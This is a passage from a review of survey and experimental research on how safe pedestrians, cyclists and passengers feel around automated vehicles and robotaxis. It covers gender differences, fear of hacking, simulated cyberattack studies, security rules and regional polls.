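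The sample is a larger concern. The researchers advertised a survey about autonomous vehicles, and nearly two-thirds of respondents were men, possibly because men who liked the technology were especially keen to take part. Weighting corrects the share of men, but the men who answered may still like the technology more than most men do. In British Columbia, where the advertisement mentioned only crosswalks and people rated particular encounters, automation didn't produce an extra gap between women and men in the same direction. The extra gap in Britain may therefore come from opinions about automated cars in general, and might be much smaller at an actual crossing.

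Age had a different effect. Younger people saw walking near human-driven cars as riskier than older people did (a correlation of −0.20 between age and perceived risk), but age made no difference near automated cars (−0.02). Hulse and colleagues suggest that this is because younger people have less experience of traffic or know that they are more likely to die in it. Neither reason would apply to automated cars, which hardly anyone had encountered. Young people's greater fear of traffic and older people's greater suspicion of new technology may also have cancelled each other out. Younger participants were more likely to be positive about automated cars in general, and the few participants who opposed them outright had an average age of about 50.

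### Anxiety and enthusiasm

In *Sharing the Road with Autonomous Vehicles*, Nair and Bhat (2021) investigated why some groups feel less safe than others. They used answers from 5,341 American adults in a May 2017 Pew Research Center survey, conducted before Elaine Herzberg's death. Respondents chose from four answers to the safety question, "How safe would you feel sharing the road with a driverless passenger vehicle?" The question didn't mention walking or cycling, so many respondents probably imagined themselves driving.

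Pew also asked how enthusiastic and how worried people were about the development of driverless vehicles. Nair and Bhat treated these answers as signs of two underlying feelings, enthusiasm and anxiety, and estimated their effects together with those of age, gender, education and other traits. The part of the model that concerns gender and anxiety can be simplified to

anxiety = aW + other traits + chance

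safety index = b × anxiety + dW + other factors + chance

W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the safety index works as in the ordered model described earlier. The number a is how much more anxious women are than men with the same other traits, and b is how much each unit of anxiety changes the index. Gender affects perceived safety partly by affecting anxiety, which is called mediation, and a × b is the size of this indirect effect. The number d is the direct effect, which is any difference in perceived safety between women and men who are equally anxious. Enthusiasm and awareness of the technology add other indirect effects, and the total effect of gender is the sum of d and all the indirect effects.

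Nair and Bhat found no significant direct effect of gender on perceived safety. Women were less enthusiastic and more anxious than men, and both lower enthusiasm and higher anxiety were associated with lower perceived safety. Lower enthusiasm accounted for more of the gender difference than anxiety did, though later papers tend to emphasise anxiety. Anxiety contributed more to the gender difference than to the differences by age or education.

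Women can feel less safe than men even when the direct effect of gender, d, is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women score 0.4 lower on enthusiasm and that each unit of enthusiasm raises the safety index by 0.5, so their index falls by 0.2. If they also score 0.4 higher on anxiety and each unit of anxiety lowers the index by 0.25, it falls by another 0.1. In the earlier invented example, a total drop of 0.3 cut the share answering "safe" or better by about ten percentage points. Gill and colleagues write at one point that Nair and Bhat did not find gender significantly related to perceived safety, but this is true only of the direct effect.

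The model also can't establish whether enthusiasm and anxiety about driverless cars influence perceived safety or the reverse, because Pew asked all these questions in a single survey. Nair and Bhat assumed the first direction, but someone who would feel unsafe sharing the road with a driverless car has a good reason to worry about driverless cars and little reason to be enthusiastic about them. They also removed statistically insignificant links one at a time, so there may still be a direct effect that they couldn't detect.

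Even if Nair and Bhat are right about the order, saying that women feel less safe because they are less enthusiastic and more worried doesn't explain why they hold those attitudes. Nair and Bhat suggest that women are more averse to risk and that men place more value on new experiences, but they didn't measure either trait. They also didn't use a rating of ordinary traffic, so they couldn't separate anxiety about automation from a general sense that roads are dangerous, a distinction the British figures partly allow.

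Some differences between men and women didn't depend on perceived safety. Women were more likely to support separate lanes for automated vehicles, restrictions near places such as schools, and a rule requiring a person in the driver's seat, even when they felt as safe as men and were as interested in riding. In Britain, men had 1.84 times the odds of a positive rather than an uncertain attitude when their risk ratings and other traits were the same as women's. Women might therefore still be less willing to accept the vehicles even if they felt as safe as men.

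### Familiarity and experience

Women in the Pew survey had heard less about automated vehicles than men, and people who had heard more felt safer. But Nair and Bhat attribute only 6% of the effect of gender on perceived safety to awareness, so by their estimate even closing the whole awareness gap would do little to make women feel as safe as men. They still recommend information campaigns through book clubs, parent groups and professions in which most workers are women.

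Familiarity may matter in ways that asking people what they have heard doesn't capture. In the British survey, automation more than doubled the gender gap in perceived risk for car passengers, from 0.33 to 0.75 points, but raised it only from 0.38 to 0.48 for train passengers. Automated trains had been carrying passengers in London for decades, so women may have been wary of an unfamiliar vehicle rather than of automation itself. But trains also run on separate tracks, and both sexes rated their risk on trains close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a gap.

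Unequal direct experience can't explain much of the gap in 2016, when hardly anyone in Britain had encountered an automated car, but it could matter more now. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that 10.2% of men and 4.1% of women in a national survey from early 2026 had ridden in an automated vehicle. People who had ridden in one were about three times as likely to feel comfortable walking or cycling near one, and 22% of all adults felt comfortable doing so.

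These figures are enough to estimate how large a gender gap unequal riding could produce by itself. Assume that the survey covers equal numbers of men and women, so 7.15% of adults have ridden. Assume also that riders are three times as likely as non-riders to be comfortable, whatever their sex, and that men and women are otherwise the same. If c is the share of non-riders who are comfortable, then

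0.9285c + 0.0715 × 3c = 0.22

which makes c about 19.2%, and the share among riders about 57.7%. The expected shares for each sex are

men: 0.898 × 19.2% + 0.102 × 57.7% = 23.2%

women: 0.959 × 19.2% + 0.041 × 57.7% = 20.8%

The difference in how many men and women have ridden would therefore produce a gap of about 2.3 percentage points before rounding. The share of people who have ridden is only 6.1 points higher among men, so no ratio between riders and non-riders could produce a larger gap than that if the ratio were the same for both sexes.

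Batur and Pendyala report that men were more comfortable than women. The size of that gap can be roughly estimated from the British ratings, in which the gap near automated cars was 0.84 points, or about 0.54 standard deviations. If comfort follows a bell curve and 22% of adults are comfortable overall, a gap of that size would mean that about 30% of men and 14% of women are comfortable. Unequal riding would then account for about a seventh of the 16-percentage-point gap. This estimate is crude because it combines two countries, two questions and surveys ten years apart, but the real gap would have to be very small for riding to explain most of it.

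The estimate of 2.3 points is probably too high, because it assumes that riding caused all of the riders' extra comfort. Many must have been comfortable with the technology before they got in. If riding caused only half of the extra comfort, the estimate would fall to about 1.2 points. Riding may also be rarer than the survey suggests. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) gives a lower national figure from the same winter, and reducing both sexes' riding rates in proportion would cut the 2.3-point estimate to about 1.7.

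People also gain experience with robotaxis as pedestrians. A man and a woman who live on the same street see much the same robotaxis go by, so men's and women's experience on foot may differ less than their experience as passengers. A good test of whether experience explains the gap in perceived safety would compare men and women who encounter the vehicles equally often.

### Safety from the driver

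A robotaxi has no driver, which can make a woman feel safer if she fears being alone with one. Hulse and colleagues asked only about accidents, so their ratings don't include this benefit.

In the University of Southern California's survey of Los Angeles County, people gave ride services one rating for safety from harassment or crime and another for safety from crashes. The USC Schaeffer Center reports the harassment ratings by sex.

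| Rated "safe" or "very safe" from harassment or crime | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber or Lyft with a driver | 23% | 13% | 10 points |
| Robotaxi | 25% | 21% | 4 points |

Removing the driver made little difference to men but raised the share of women who felt safe by eight percentage points. However, LAist reports that only 9% of residents considered robotaxis safe from crashes, compared with 12% for services with a driver. According to MyNewsLA, the researchers were unsure whether residents distrusted Waymo's technology or feared how other drivers would react to it.

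Women may value the absence of a driver and still worry more about the car. In a survey described by InsideEVs, 56% of women in areas served by Waymo were more concerned about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. Women in Waymo's areas may be less concerned about the technology because they see the cars every day, but women in the large cities that Waymo serves probably also differ from other women in age, education and politics.

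Waymo has made women's safety part of its marketing. WTOP's *Could driverless car service make women feel safer calling a ride* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo's head of consumer research said women in particular were responding to the company's safety claims, which were about crashes. In June, the company launched a national advertising campaign called "Because", which Waymo's *Driven by Purpose* (2026) presents as an invitation to discuss the future of driving. In November, it turned to women's safety in driverless taxis. In *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis*, Chemello (2026) wrote that betting on women feeling safer in these taxis gave her "a cynical little bit of queasiness".

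The advertised benefit, the absence of a potentially threatening driver, is for passengers. It does not assure a woman crossing in front of a robotaxi that the vehicle will detect her and stop, and it may even make crossing feel less safe for a pedestrian used to making eye contact with drivers.

Nair and Bhat had proposed much the same marketing years earlier to make women more enthusiastic about riding. They expected this enthusiasm to also make people feel safer sharing the road. That would follow if any kind of enthusiasm improved perceived safety, but Pew asked about the development of driverless vehicles in general, not about riding in them. Someone can look forward to a taxi ride without a stranger driving and feel no safer crossing in front of the same car. To find out whether the marketing affects both, researchers would need to ask the same women about riding and crossing before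 and after they see the advertisements.

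## Fears of hacking and terrorism

An empty driver's seat removes one person whom a passenger might fear, but it can make people on the street imagine someone else controlling the car remotely. *User Perceptions of Safety and Security*, a University of California white paper that covers pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers, asks who is being kept safe "from what (or whom)". The threat could be a failing sensor or a hacker. Engineers usually call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against attackers "security", but a pedestrian who says they feel unsafe may be worried about either accidents or attackers.

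The simplest fear is that a hacker takes over one car and steers it at someone. In UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025), Phil Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University, describes a worst case in which hackers compromise hundreds of vehicles at once. A software fault could also affect a whole fleet, since its cars run much the same program.

People may also fear that terrorists will use automated cars as weapons, as they have used ordinary vehicles. In 2017, a man drove a rented truck down a Manhattan bike path and killed eight people. The police shot and arrested him, a risk that someone steering a car remotely would not run.

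### Why an attack might frighten people more than a fault

A random fault is unlikely to occur in the few seconds when a particular person is crossing, but an attacker can choose a time when a street is crowded. Waiting for a car to slow down protects a pedestrian if the car hasn't detected them, but it helps less if an attacker is steering the car at them.

Shared software also changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose, with invented odds, that each of Waymo's 3,500 cars has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing dangerously. If the cars fail independently, about 1.3 of them fail per year, almost always one at a time. If they share a single weakness and can only fail together, all 3,500 fail on the same day about once every 2,700 years on average. The average number of failures per year is the same in both cases, but someone can reasonably fear the mass failure more.

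Bystanders can do very little about an attack, and they can't tell whether someone has hacked a passing car. Sometimes nobody in the car could help either. Tesla's Cybercab, for example, which began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals.

These are good reasons to expect hacking to frighten people more than malfunction does. There is surprisingly little survey evidence that it does.

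### How often people mention hacking

*Autonomous vehicles*, an article on consumer attitudes in 2025 by the market research company GWI, reports that 9% of people named cybersecurity as their biggest concern about automated vehicles, while 36% named safety and reliability. If each person could name only one concern, the 9% excludes people who worry about hacking but worry more about crashes. The figures also cover concerns about automated vehicles in general, and many people were probably thinking about riding in one.

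Some people may not understand survey questions about cybersecurity. In *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues asked 163 UK adults to rate how much they wanted each of ten features in an automated car, including comfort, design and reliability. "Cyber", meaning the car's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, came last. Some participants later commented that they hadn't known what the word meant. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan, they added a short definition of each feature, and cyber rose to fifth place in both countries. Most of the other features hardly moved, so the definition probably caused the rise.

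Marcinkiewicz and colleagues describe a 2023 survey by Khan and others of 2,062 people in Australia, New Zealand, the US and the UK. People who understood automated vehicles and cybersecurity better considered security problems a more important barrier to introducing the vehicles, but more educated people considered them less important. In most research on perceived safety, people who are more familiar with automated vehicles tend to feel safer. Knowledge might therefore make people less afraid of the car's driving and more afraid of hackers, and researchers would miss this if they asked only one question about familiarity.

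Some older surveys found more concern. *Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation* (2023) cites a 2015 survey by Kyriakidis and others in which 5,000 people were most concerned about software hacking or misuse, legal issues and safety. The samples and questions differed between surveys, so this doesn't show that fear of hacking has since fallen. Respondents who rate every item on a list can report strong worry about hacking even if it isn't their greatest worry.

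*Urban Mobility in the Age of Automation* also points out that research on safety concerns has mainly covered people who might use the vehicles, although pedestrians and cyclists have to share the road with them. Even studies of pedestrians may leave hacking out. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) describes a virtual reality experiment on external displays that tell pedestrians what a car will do. Participants answered five questions about risk, covering malfunctions, interference with human-driven vehicles, and encounters with pedestrians or non-motorised vehicles. On the questions about malfunctions and human-driven vehicles, 82.5% were unconcerned. On those about pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles, only 42% were unconcerned and 30% were concerned. Since their concern varied with the risk, participants might have answered differently about hackers.

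The evidence on terrorism is even more limited. The Phoenix survey is unusual in covering it, but the later summaries of that survey omit the result.

### A question that mixed two fears

In a Spanish survey, Lijarcio, Useche and colleagues (2019, *Perceived benefits and constraints in vehicle automation*) asked 1,205 drivers how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that automated systems "could easily break down, or be hacked, thus compromising my safety". The average answer was 3.81, which is fairly strong agreement, but because the question combined malfunction and hacking, there is no way to tell which of them drivers had in mind.

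Suppose people answer a question about both breakdowns and hacking according to whichever they fear more. In one hypothetical country, everyone rates their fear of breakdowns at 3.8 and their fear of hackers at 2. In another, the ratings are reversed. Both countries would score 3.8, even though residents of the first want more reliable cars and residents of the second want more secure ones.

The drivers agreed almost equally with another item in the questionnaire, which said that an automated vehicle might not be "smart" enough to guarantee their safety (average 3.79). The statement that mentioned hackers therefore didn't get noticeably more agreement than one about the car's competence. But the comparison is rough because the two statements differ in other ways too, and the drivers might have agreed less with a statement about breakdowns alone.

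The survey can't show whether women fear hacking more than men do either. Lijarcio and colleagues combined this item with four others into a perceived safety score from 5 to 25, on which women averaged 12.62 and men 13.75. That gap is statistically significant, at about a third of a standard deviation, but it could come entirely from the other four items. Khan and others found that views of security barriers differed by gender, though Marcinkiewicz and colleagues don't say in which direction. Women in the US were more anxious than men about driverless vehicles in general, but it is unclear how much of that difference came from fear of hacking.

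The Spanish drivers were also rating their own safety on a journey. Separate statements about hacking and breakdowns would have distinguished the two fears, but only a question about walking or cycling could have shown how either fear affects people outside the car.

### Simulated attacks on passengers

Better-worded questions can't establish whether the fear makes people feel less safe. As with the Phoenix results, people who already feel unsafe may cite hackers as a reason, and general distrust of technology may produce both answers. To show that the fear does reduce perceived safety, researchers have to create or increase it in some people, then compare their safety ratings with those of otherwise similar people or with their own ratings when nothing has gone wrong. Several experiments have done something like this, but with passengers or drivers.

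Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, gave 50 people three robotaxi rides, in varying order, in a driving simulator in Coventry. One ride was normal. In another, the car left its planned route without notice. In the third, the passenger's tablet froze and displayed a demand for money to resume the trip. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each ride.

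| Average rating out of 5 | Normal ride | Unexplained change of route | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks made the same people feel much less safe. Perceived safety fell by nearly twice as many points as trust did, so experiments that measure only trust may be a poor guide to how safe people feel.

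The results also suggest that much of the fear had little to do with hackers. The unexplained change of route lowered perceived safety by 1.14 points, about three-quarters of the drop caused by the ransom demand. Nothing on that ride indicated an attack, and many passengers may have assumed that the car had malfunctioned. A fourth ride with an equally alarming but clearly accidental fault would have helped to separate fear of hacking from fear of malfunction. The participants were also mostly young, 80% had a master's degree or doctorate, and only 16 were women.

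Marcinkiewicz and colleagues measured trust before and after an attack in their UK and Japanese experiments. Participants read a review of an automated car, then watched an animated journey from inside it. After several uneventful encounters with buses, the dashboard malfunctioned and a warning sounded, which the researchers attributed to a cyberattack. Among the 163 people in the first experiment, average trust in the car fell from 79.7 to 34.2 out of 100. It fell from 76.2 to 32.2 in the second UK sample and from 65.8 to 35.7 in Japan.

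The fall in the first experiment looks less dramatic given that the same people had rated their trust in self-driving cars in general at only 36.6 before reading the review, which gave the car star ratings. The review seems to have created a good deal of trust in this car, and the attack removed it. By the end, trust in self-driving cars in general had risen slightly, to 41.1, although willingness to use one had fallen from 49.8 to 42.6. These averages don't support UNSW's report that most people tested in the UK and Japan would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack, though a real attack with victims could have a much larger effect than an animation.

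The company's response to the attack affected trust in the car more than its preparation did. In the first experiment, trust ended at about 44 among people who read that the company had responded well and about 25 among those who read that it had responded badly. The car's security rating made no significant difference to final trust.

Every participant saw an attack, so the experiments can't show whether the same dashboard failure would have reduced trust as much if the researchers had blamed a software bug. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) came closer to testing this in *Under pressure*. They exposed 38 people in a driving simulator to both a ransom message and a silent failure in which the turn signals disappeared from the car's screens. But a ransom message is much easier to notice than a missing turn signal, which could explain any difference in participants' reactions.

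*What if passengers experienced cyberattacks* (Ferriès, Payre and colleagues, 2025) examined passengers' perceived safety, but its scenarios also included pedestrians and cyclists. The 420 participants rated perceived safety in stories about someone riding in an automated shuttle during an attack. Ratings were higher when traffic was light and few vulnerable road users were crossing. Participants may have worried about whom the shuttle might hit, or thought that any journey through heavy traffic was more dangerous. Ratings were also higher when the attack targeted the passenger's phone. An attack that only steals data may worry a passenger but poses little threat to a cyclist outside.

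### What an experiment with pedestrians would need

No known experiment has measured pedestrians' or cyclists' perceived safety before and after telling them about an attack. The closest is a study of a faulty display, *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019). In virtual reality, 18 people each decided 12 times whether to cross in front of an automated car. A green figure on the front of the car meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For half of the participants, the display was wrong on the ninth attempt.

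Perceived safety dropped sharply after the error but recovered within the few remaining attempts. An attack might have a more lasting effect, because a correct display on the next car doesn't show that the attacker is gone. But people may forget a news report about hackers even sooner than an error they experienced themselves. With only nine people in each group, a comparison between the groups could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations.

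The experiment suggested for Phoenix, in which half of the respondents see a report about a hacked car, would be more informative with three randomly chosen groups. One would read about an attack on a robotaxi, one about a software fault with the same consequences, and one about something unrelated. Everyone would rate how safe they felt crossing in front of a robotaxi, both before and after reading. If A, F and N are the average changes in the ratings of the attack, fault and neutral groups, then

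effect of reading about the attack = A − N

extra effect of its being deliberate = A − F

Suppose ratings of perceived safety fall by 0.6 points after the report of an attack, 0.5 after the report of a fault and 0.1 after the neutral report. Compared with the neutral report, the attack report lowered ratings by 0.5 points and the fault report lowered them by 0.4, so only 0.1 points of the attack report's effect came from the failure being deliberate. Without the fault group, researchers would attribute the whole 0.5 to fear of hackers.

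Detecting such a small extra effect would take a large sample. If 0.1 points is a tenth of a standard deviation, comparing the groups' final ratings would require about 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Also using the earlier ratings would reduce that number. The researchers would also have to repeat the questions weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

### The security record

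No publicly known attack appears to have injured a pedestrian or cyclist by taking control of an automated vehicle. This is reassuring, but weaker evidence than the crash figures. US operators must report certain crashes to the federal government, but those reports need not include hacking attempts that cause no crash.

The absence of a disaster so far is also weaker evidence of safety from attacks than of safety in ordinary driving. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, and nearly every mile tests whether they can detect people and stop. Those miles don't test the fleet's security in the same way, because the danger depends on whether someone capable decides to attack. Waymo has been selling rides for about eight years. Even if attacks on whole fleets happened at random once every 2.7 years on average, an eight-year period would have a 5% chance of passing without one.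 The past rate may also be a poor guide to the future, since fleets become more attractive targets as they grow.

Hackers can, in principle, control a car remotely. In 2015, two security researchers took over some functions of a Jeep, an ordinary connected car, from miles away while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) describes research which found that more than a third of the software weaknesses in connected cars come from outside apps, websites and cloud services. This finding also concerns connected cars in general rather than automated vehicles specifically, and a software weakness doesn't necessarily let a hacker steer the car.

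Experts can consider hacking a serious problem without expecting the attacks people may imagine, such as hijacked cars running people over. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, calls hacking the biggest risk of robotaxis in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*, an interview by 林 (2026) for Taiwan's Central News Agency. She says malware could force vehicles to stop until someone fixes the problem. She still thinks that automated vehicles with enough support could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers. A stopped fleet could block crossings and bike lanes, which would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger.

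Criminals can also misuse a robotaxi without hacking it. In *Robotaxi pomáhá zlodějům*, Fikar describes a burglar who took a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio in January 2026, filled the boot with stolen clothes and rode away. The burglar had probably paid with a prepaid card, and Waymo had deleted the in-car video by the time the police obtained a warrant. Stronger protection against hackers would not have prevented this, because the burglar ordered the ride as a customer.

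### Security rules

The main international rules are UN Regulation 155, which covers how manufacturers manage cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates. A technical standard, ISO/SAE 21434, gives engineers a method for judging how likely an attack is and how much it could harm safety, privacy, operations and finances. Alam and colleagues want such assessments to include the effect on how safe people feel, although their evidence covers only passengers.

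Marcinkiewicz and colleagues write that Japan adopted the UN regulations early and made them compulsory, while the UK still relies largely on voluntary guidance on automated vehicle security. In the US, the road safety regulator's 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is also voluntary. Waymo says it has a "robust process" for dealing with threats, but The National's *Driverless vehicles are now in hackers' crosshairs* (2025) notes that the company's website gives little detail.

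In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting sales of connected cars with certain Chinese and Russian technology, warning that foreign adversaries could use it to collect data or manipulate cars remotely. In the opinion piece *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, Fix (2026) questions why Waymo is allowed to use vehicles built in China. Waymo says its own American technology makes the vehicles secure, but Fix asks who is checking that they are.

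It is unclear whether stricter rules would make pedestrians feel safer. In the second round of experiments by Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, people who read that a car had a high security rating initially trusted it more than people who read that it had a low one. After they had watched it drive, the rating made no significant difference to their trust until the attack. Pedestrians would seldom know a passing car's rating, and most of what they see of a robotaxi is its driving.

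## Surveys of people who live among robotaxis

San Franciscans may pass several robotaxis on a walk to work, while many Americans have never encountered one. If encounters reassure people, San Franciscans should feel safer near the vehicles than other Americans do. They are more positive in most polls, but some may have liked the technology before it arrived on their streets.

### What Americans in general expect

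The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey covered 8,567 adults nationwide in February and March 2026. According to Batur and Pendyala, 22% would feel comfortable "walking or biking" near an automated vehicle. Slightly more would feel comfortable driving alongside one (24.5%) or riding alone in one (24.7%).

The question asks for a single answer about walking and cycling, so it can't show whether cycling feels less safe than walking. The figure also has no baseline, because Batur and Pendyala don't report how comfortable the same people are near ordinary traffic.

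A smaller poll, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), does have a baseline. In May, YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens from its volunteer panel how safe they would feel as pedestrians in a city with driverless cars and in one without them.

| Would feel somewhat or very safe as a pedestrian | City with driverless cars | City without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27% | 65% | −38 points |
| Men | 33% | 64% | −31 |
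| Women | 22% | 65% | −43 |
| Northeast | 18% | 69% | −51 |
| Midwest | 28% | 61% | −33 |
| South | 26% | 66% | −40 |
| West | 36% | 63% | −27 |

In Pittsburgh, more volunteers felt safe near automated vehicles than near human drivers, mainly because only 17% felt safe near human drivers. YouGov's respondents were much happier with ordinary traffic, so automation could lower their sense of safety more. Asking about the two kinds of city one after the other may also have led people to exaggerate the difference.

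In this poll, men and women felt equally safe in a city without driverless cars, so the whole gender gap comes from automation. In the 2016 British survey, a little under half of the gap already existed with human drivers.

The West has had robotaxis longest and shows the smallest drop, which is consistent with the idea that familiarity reassures people. The other regions fit that idea less well, because the drop is larger in the South, where Waymo serves Austin and Atlanta, than in the Midwest. Region is also a crude measure of exposure, since most Westerners live nowhere near a robotaxi. Each regional figure for cities with driverless cars has a margin of error of roughly five to eight points.

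In YouGov (2019), 28% of Americans said they would feel safe walking in areas that allow self-driving cars, and that share has hardly changed over seven years of robotaxi expansion.

### People who have ridden in one

In the Heartbeat survey, people who had ridden in an automated vehicle were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. About one adult in five said they would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one, and this answer was also about three times as common among people who had ridden in an automated vehicle as among others. The gap was similar for riding alone, at 72% of those who had ridden in one and 21% of those who had not.

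Having ridden in a robotaxi was the strongest predictor of comfort in Batur and Pendyala's data, and they write that "nothing matters more than firsthand experience". But riders already differed from other people before they rode. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 64. Graduates and younger adults were also more comfortable near the vehicles.

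Education alone explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose one adult in seven has a graduate degree, these adults are three times as likely as everyone else to be comfortable, and riding has no effect. Given the riding rates above, people with graduate degrees would make up about 37% of riders and 13% of non-riders. Riders would then be 1.4 times as likely as non-riders to be comfortable, well short of three times.

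People's earlier opinions of the technology probably matter more, because those who already trust the vehicles are more willing to ride in them. Adjusting for age and education can't remove this selection problem, since two graduates of the same age may hold opposite views.

Pew Research Center found an even wider gap in its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Of the people who had already ridden in a driverless car, 40% said they would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The other 60% of riders would be less than very comfortable, so people don't need strong trust to take a ride. Some may have gone out of curiosity or because a friend ordered the car.

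It isn't clear how many people have ridden in a robotaxi. YouGov's poll found 4%, Pew's 5% and the Heartbeat survey about 7%, while Gallup's found 10% in October 2025 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). The highest figure is the oldest, so growth in ridership can't explain the spread. Some people may be counting trips in cars with driver assistance, so the "riders" in these comparisons may include people who have never been in a robotaxi.

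### Passengers and bystanders in the Bay Area

Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in the wild*, surveyed 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area who had encountered automated vehicles on real streets. Of these, 376 had ridden in a robotaxi. The other 435 had encountered automated vehicles only as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers.

| | Passengers | Non-passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust automated vehicles to be safe | 82% | 43–45% |
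| Concerned about system malfunction | 45% | 63% (pedestrians and cyclists) |
| Concerned about unpredictable human behaviour | about 55% | about 55% |

Guirado and colleagues report that 61% of the whole sample trusted the vehicles to be safe, 4.7 times a national rate of 13%. The 61% depends heavily on how many passengers they recruited. If p is the share of passengers and non-passengers' trust is 44%, then

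overall trust = 82p + 44(1 − p) = 44 + 38p

Passengers made up 376 of the 811 people in the sample (46%), which puts overall trust between 61% and 62%. Their share is far lower in any actual city. In YouGov's May poll, 19% of people said that driverless taxis ran in their town, and about a sixth of those had taken one. If passengers made up about a sixth of the sample, overall trust would be about 50%.

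For pedestrians and cyclists the relevant figure is the 44% among non-passengers, which is 3.4 times the national 13%, not 4.7 times.

Even 3.4 is doubtful, because the 13% seems to come from a different question. It matches a figure from a January 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports that 13% of US drivers in that survey would trust *riding* in a self-driving vehicle. InsideEVs reports that another 26% were unsure and 61% were afraid. A pedestrian could trust a robotaxi to stop at a crossing but not want to ride in one, so AAA's question probably gives a lower figure than the Bay Area question would have given nationally.

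Gallup's poll also has a 13% figure, but it is the share who think roads would be safest if every car were driverless, which is a much stronger claim. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 adults how far they would trust a driverless taxi, and 22% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Trust among the Bay Area's non-passengers, at 44%, is only twice that. Bay Area residents do appear to be more trusting than other Americans, since 44% is well above all of these national figures, but how much more is unclear.

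Guirado and colleagues suggest that having robotaxis around may raise trust among people who never ride in them, but acknowledge that the kind of people who live in the Bay Area could also explain that trust. A late 2024 YouGov survey gives some support to the second explanation. It found that 44% of city residents were enthusiastic about driverless cars, compared with 20% of people in rural areas, even though few cities had robotaxis at the time. The Bay Area also has many people who work in technology.

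Trust hardly differed between pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, at 43–45% in each group. This agrees with the Bristol trial, and there is no sign that cyclists are more wary. But if the 435 people were split evenly, each group had only about 145, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 11 points. As in Bristol, the groups were also made up of different people, who had chosen how to travel.

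### Two worries, only one of which differs

Malfunction is the concern that American drivers report most often at every level of automation, according to the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). In the Bay Area survey, passengers worried about it much less than pedestrians and cyclists did, but they worried just as much about unpredictable people. Guirado and colleagues think that passengers adjusted their view of the technology after watching it work, while the ride gave them no reason to think better of other road users.

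The pattern does count against one simple objection. If passengers were just calmer people, they should have been less worried about both.

The survey doesn't rule out the possibility that people who already trust the technology are more likely to ride. Suppaose 612 of 1,000 residents worry about malfunction and 388 don't. If 45 of the worried people and 55 of the others take a robotaxi, then 45% of passengers and 63% of non-passengers are worried, as in the survey, even though riding has changed nobody's mind. The gap arises only because unworried people are about twice as likely to ride (14% against 7%). If fear of other people's behaviour doesn't affect whether people take a robotaxi, it will be equally common among passengers and non-passengers.

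Selection would have to be stronger to explain the difference in trust. If riding changed nobody's mind, about 17% of the people who trust the vehicles would have to ride, and about 3% of those who don't, to produce 82% trust among passengers and 44% among everyone else. That is a big difference, but whether someone gets into a car with nobody at the wheel depends fairly directly on trust. Some people probably ride because they already trust the vehicles, and then trust them more afterwards. A single survey can't show how much of the 38-point gap existed before people rode and how much came from riding.

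Even if riding in robotaxis reassures people about malfunction, walking past them may not. A passenger can watch the car's decisions for twenty minutes, often on a screen that shows what it has detected, but a pedestrian at the kerb sees only a few seconds of one manoeuvre.

### Doubt in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County is a useful comparison because the University of Southern California's survey there had a better sample than most. The university recruits its panel from randomly chosen postal addresses, lends tablets to people without internet access and offers the questions in English and Spanish (Thomas and Sandlin, 2026, *Mobility & Sustainability Tracking Report, Waves 1-6*). In 2026, 71% of invited panel members completed the survey, and the researchers weighted the 1,280 responses to match the county's adults.

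Nine percent of respondents considered robotaxis safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. The figure for Uber and Lyft was 12%, but the difference is not statistically significant. The USC Schaeffer Center reports 19% for buses, 23% for the Metro and 27% for private vehicles.

The gap between 9% in Los Angeles and 44% in the Bay Area may reflect the wording of the questions more than any difference between the cities. The Los Angeles question asked about accidents, and it drew low ratings for everything. Thomas and Sandlin report from the same survey that only 27% of residents consider private vehicles safe from accidents, while 77% consider them safe when the question doesn't single out accidents.

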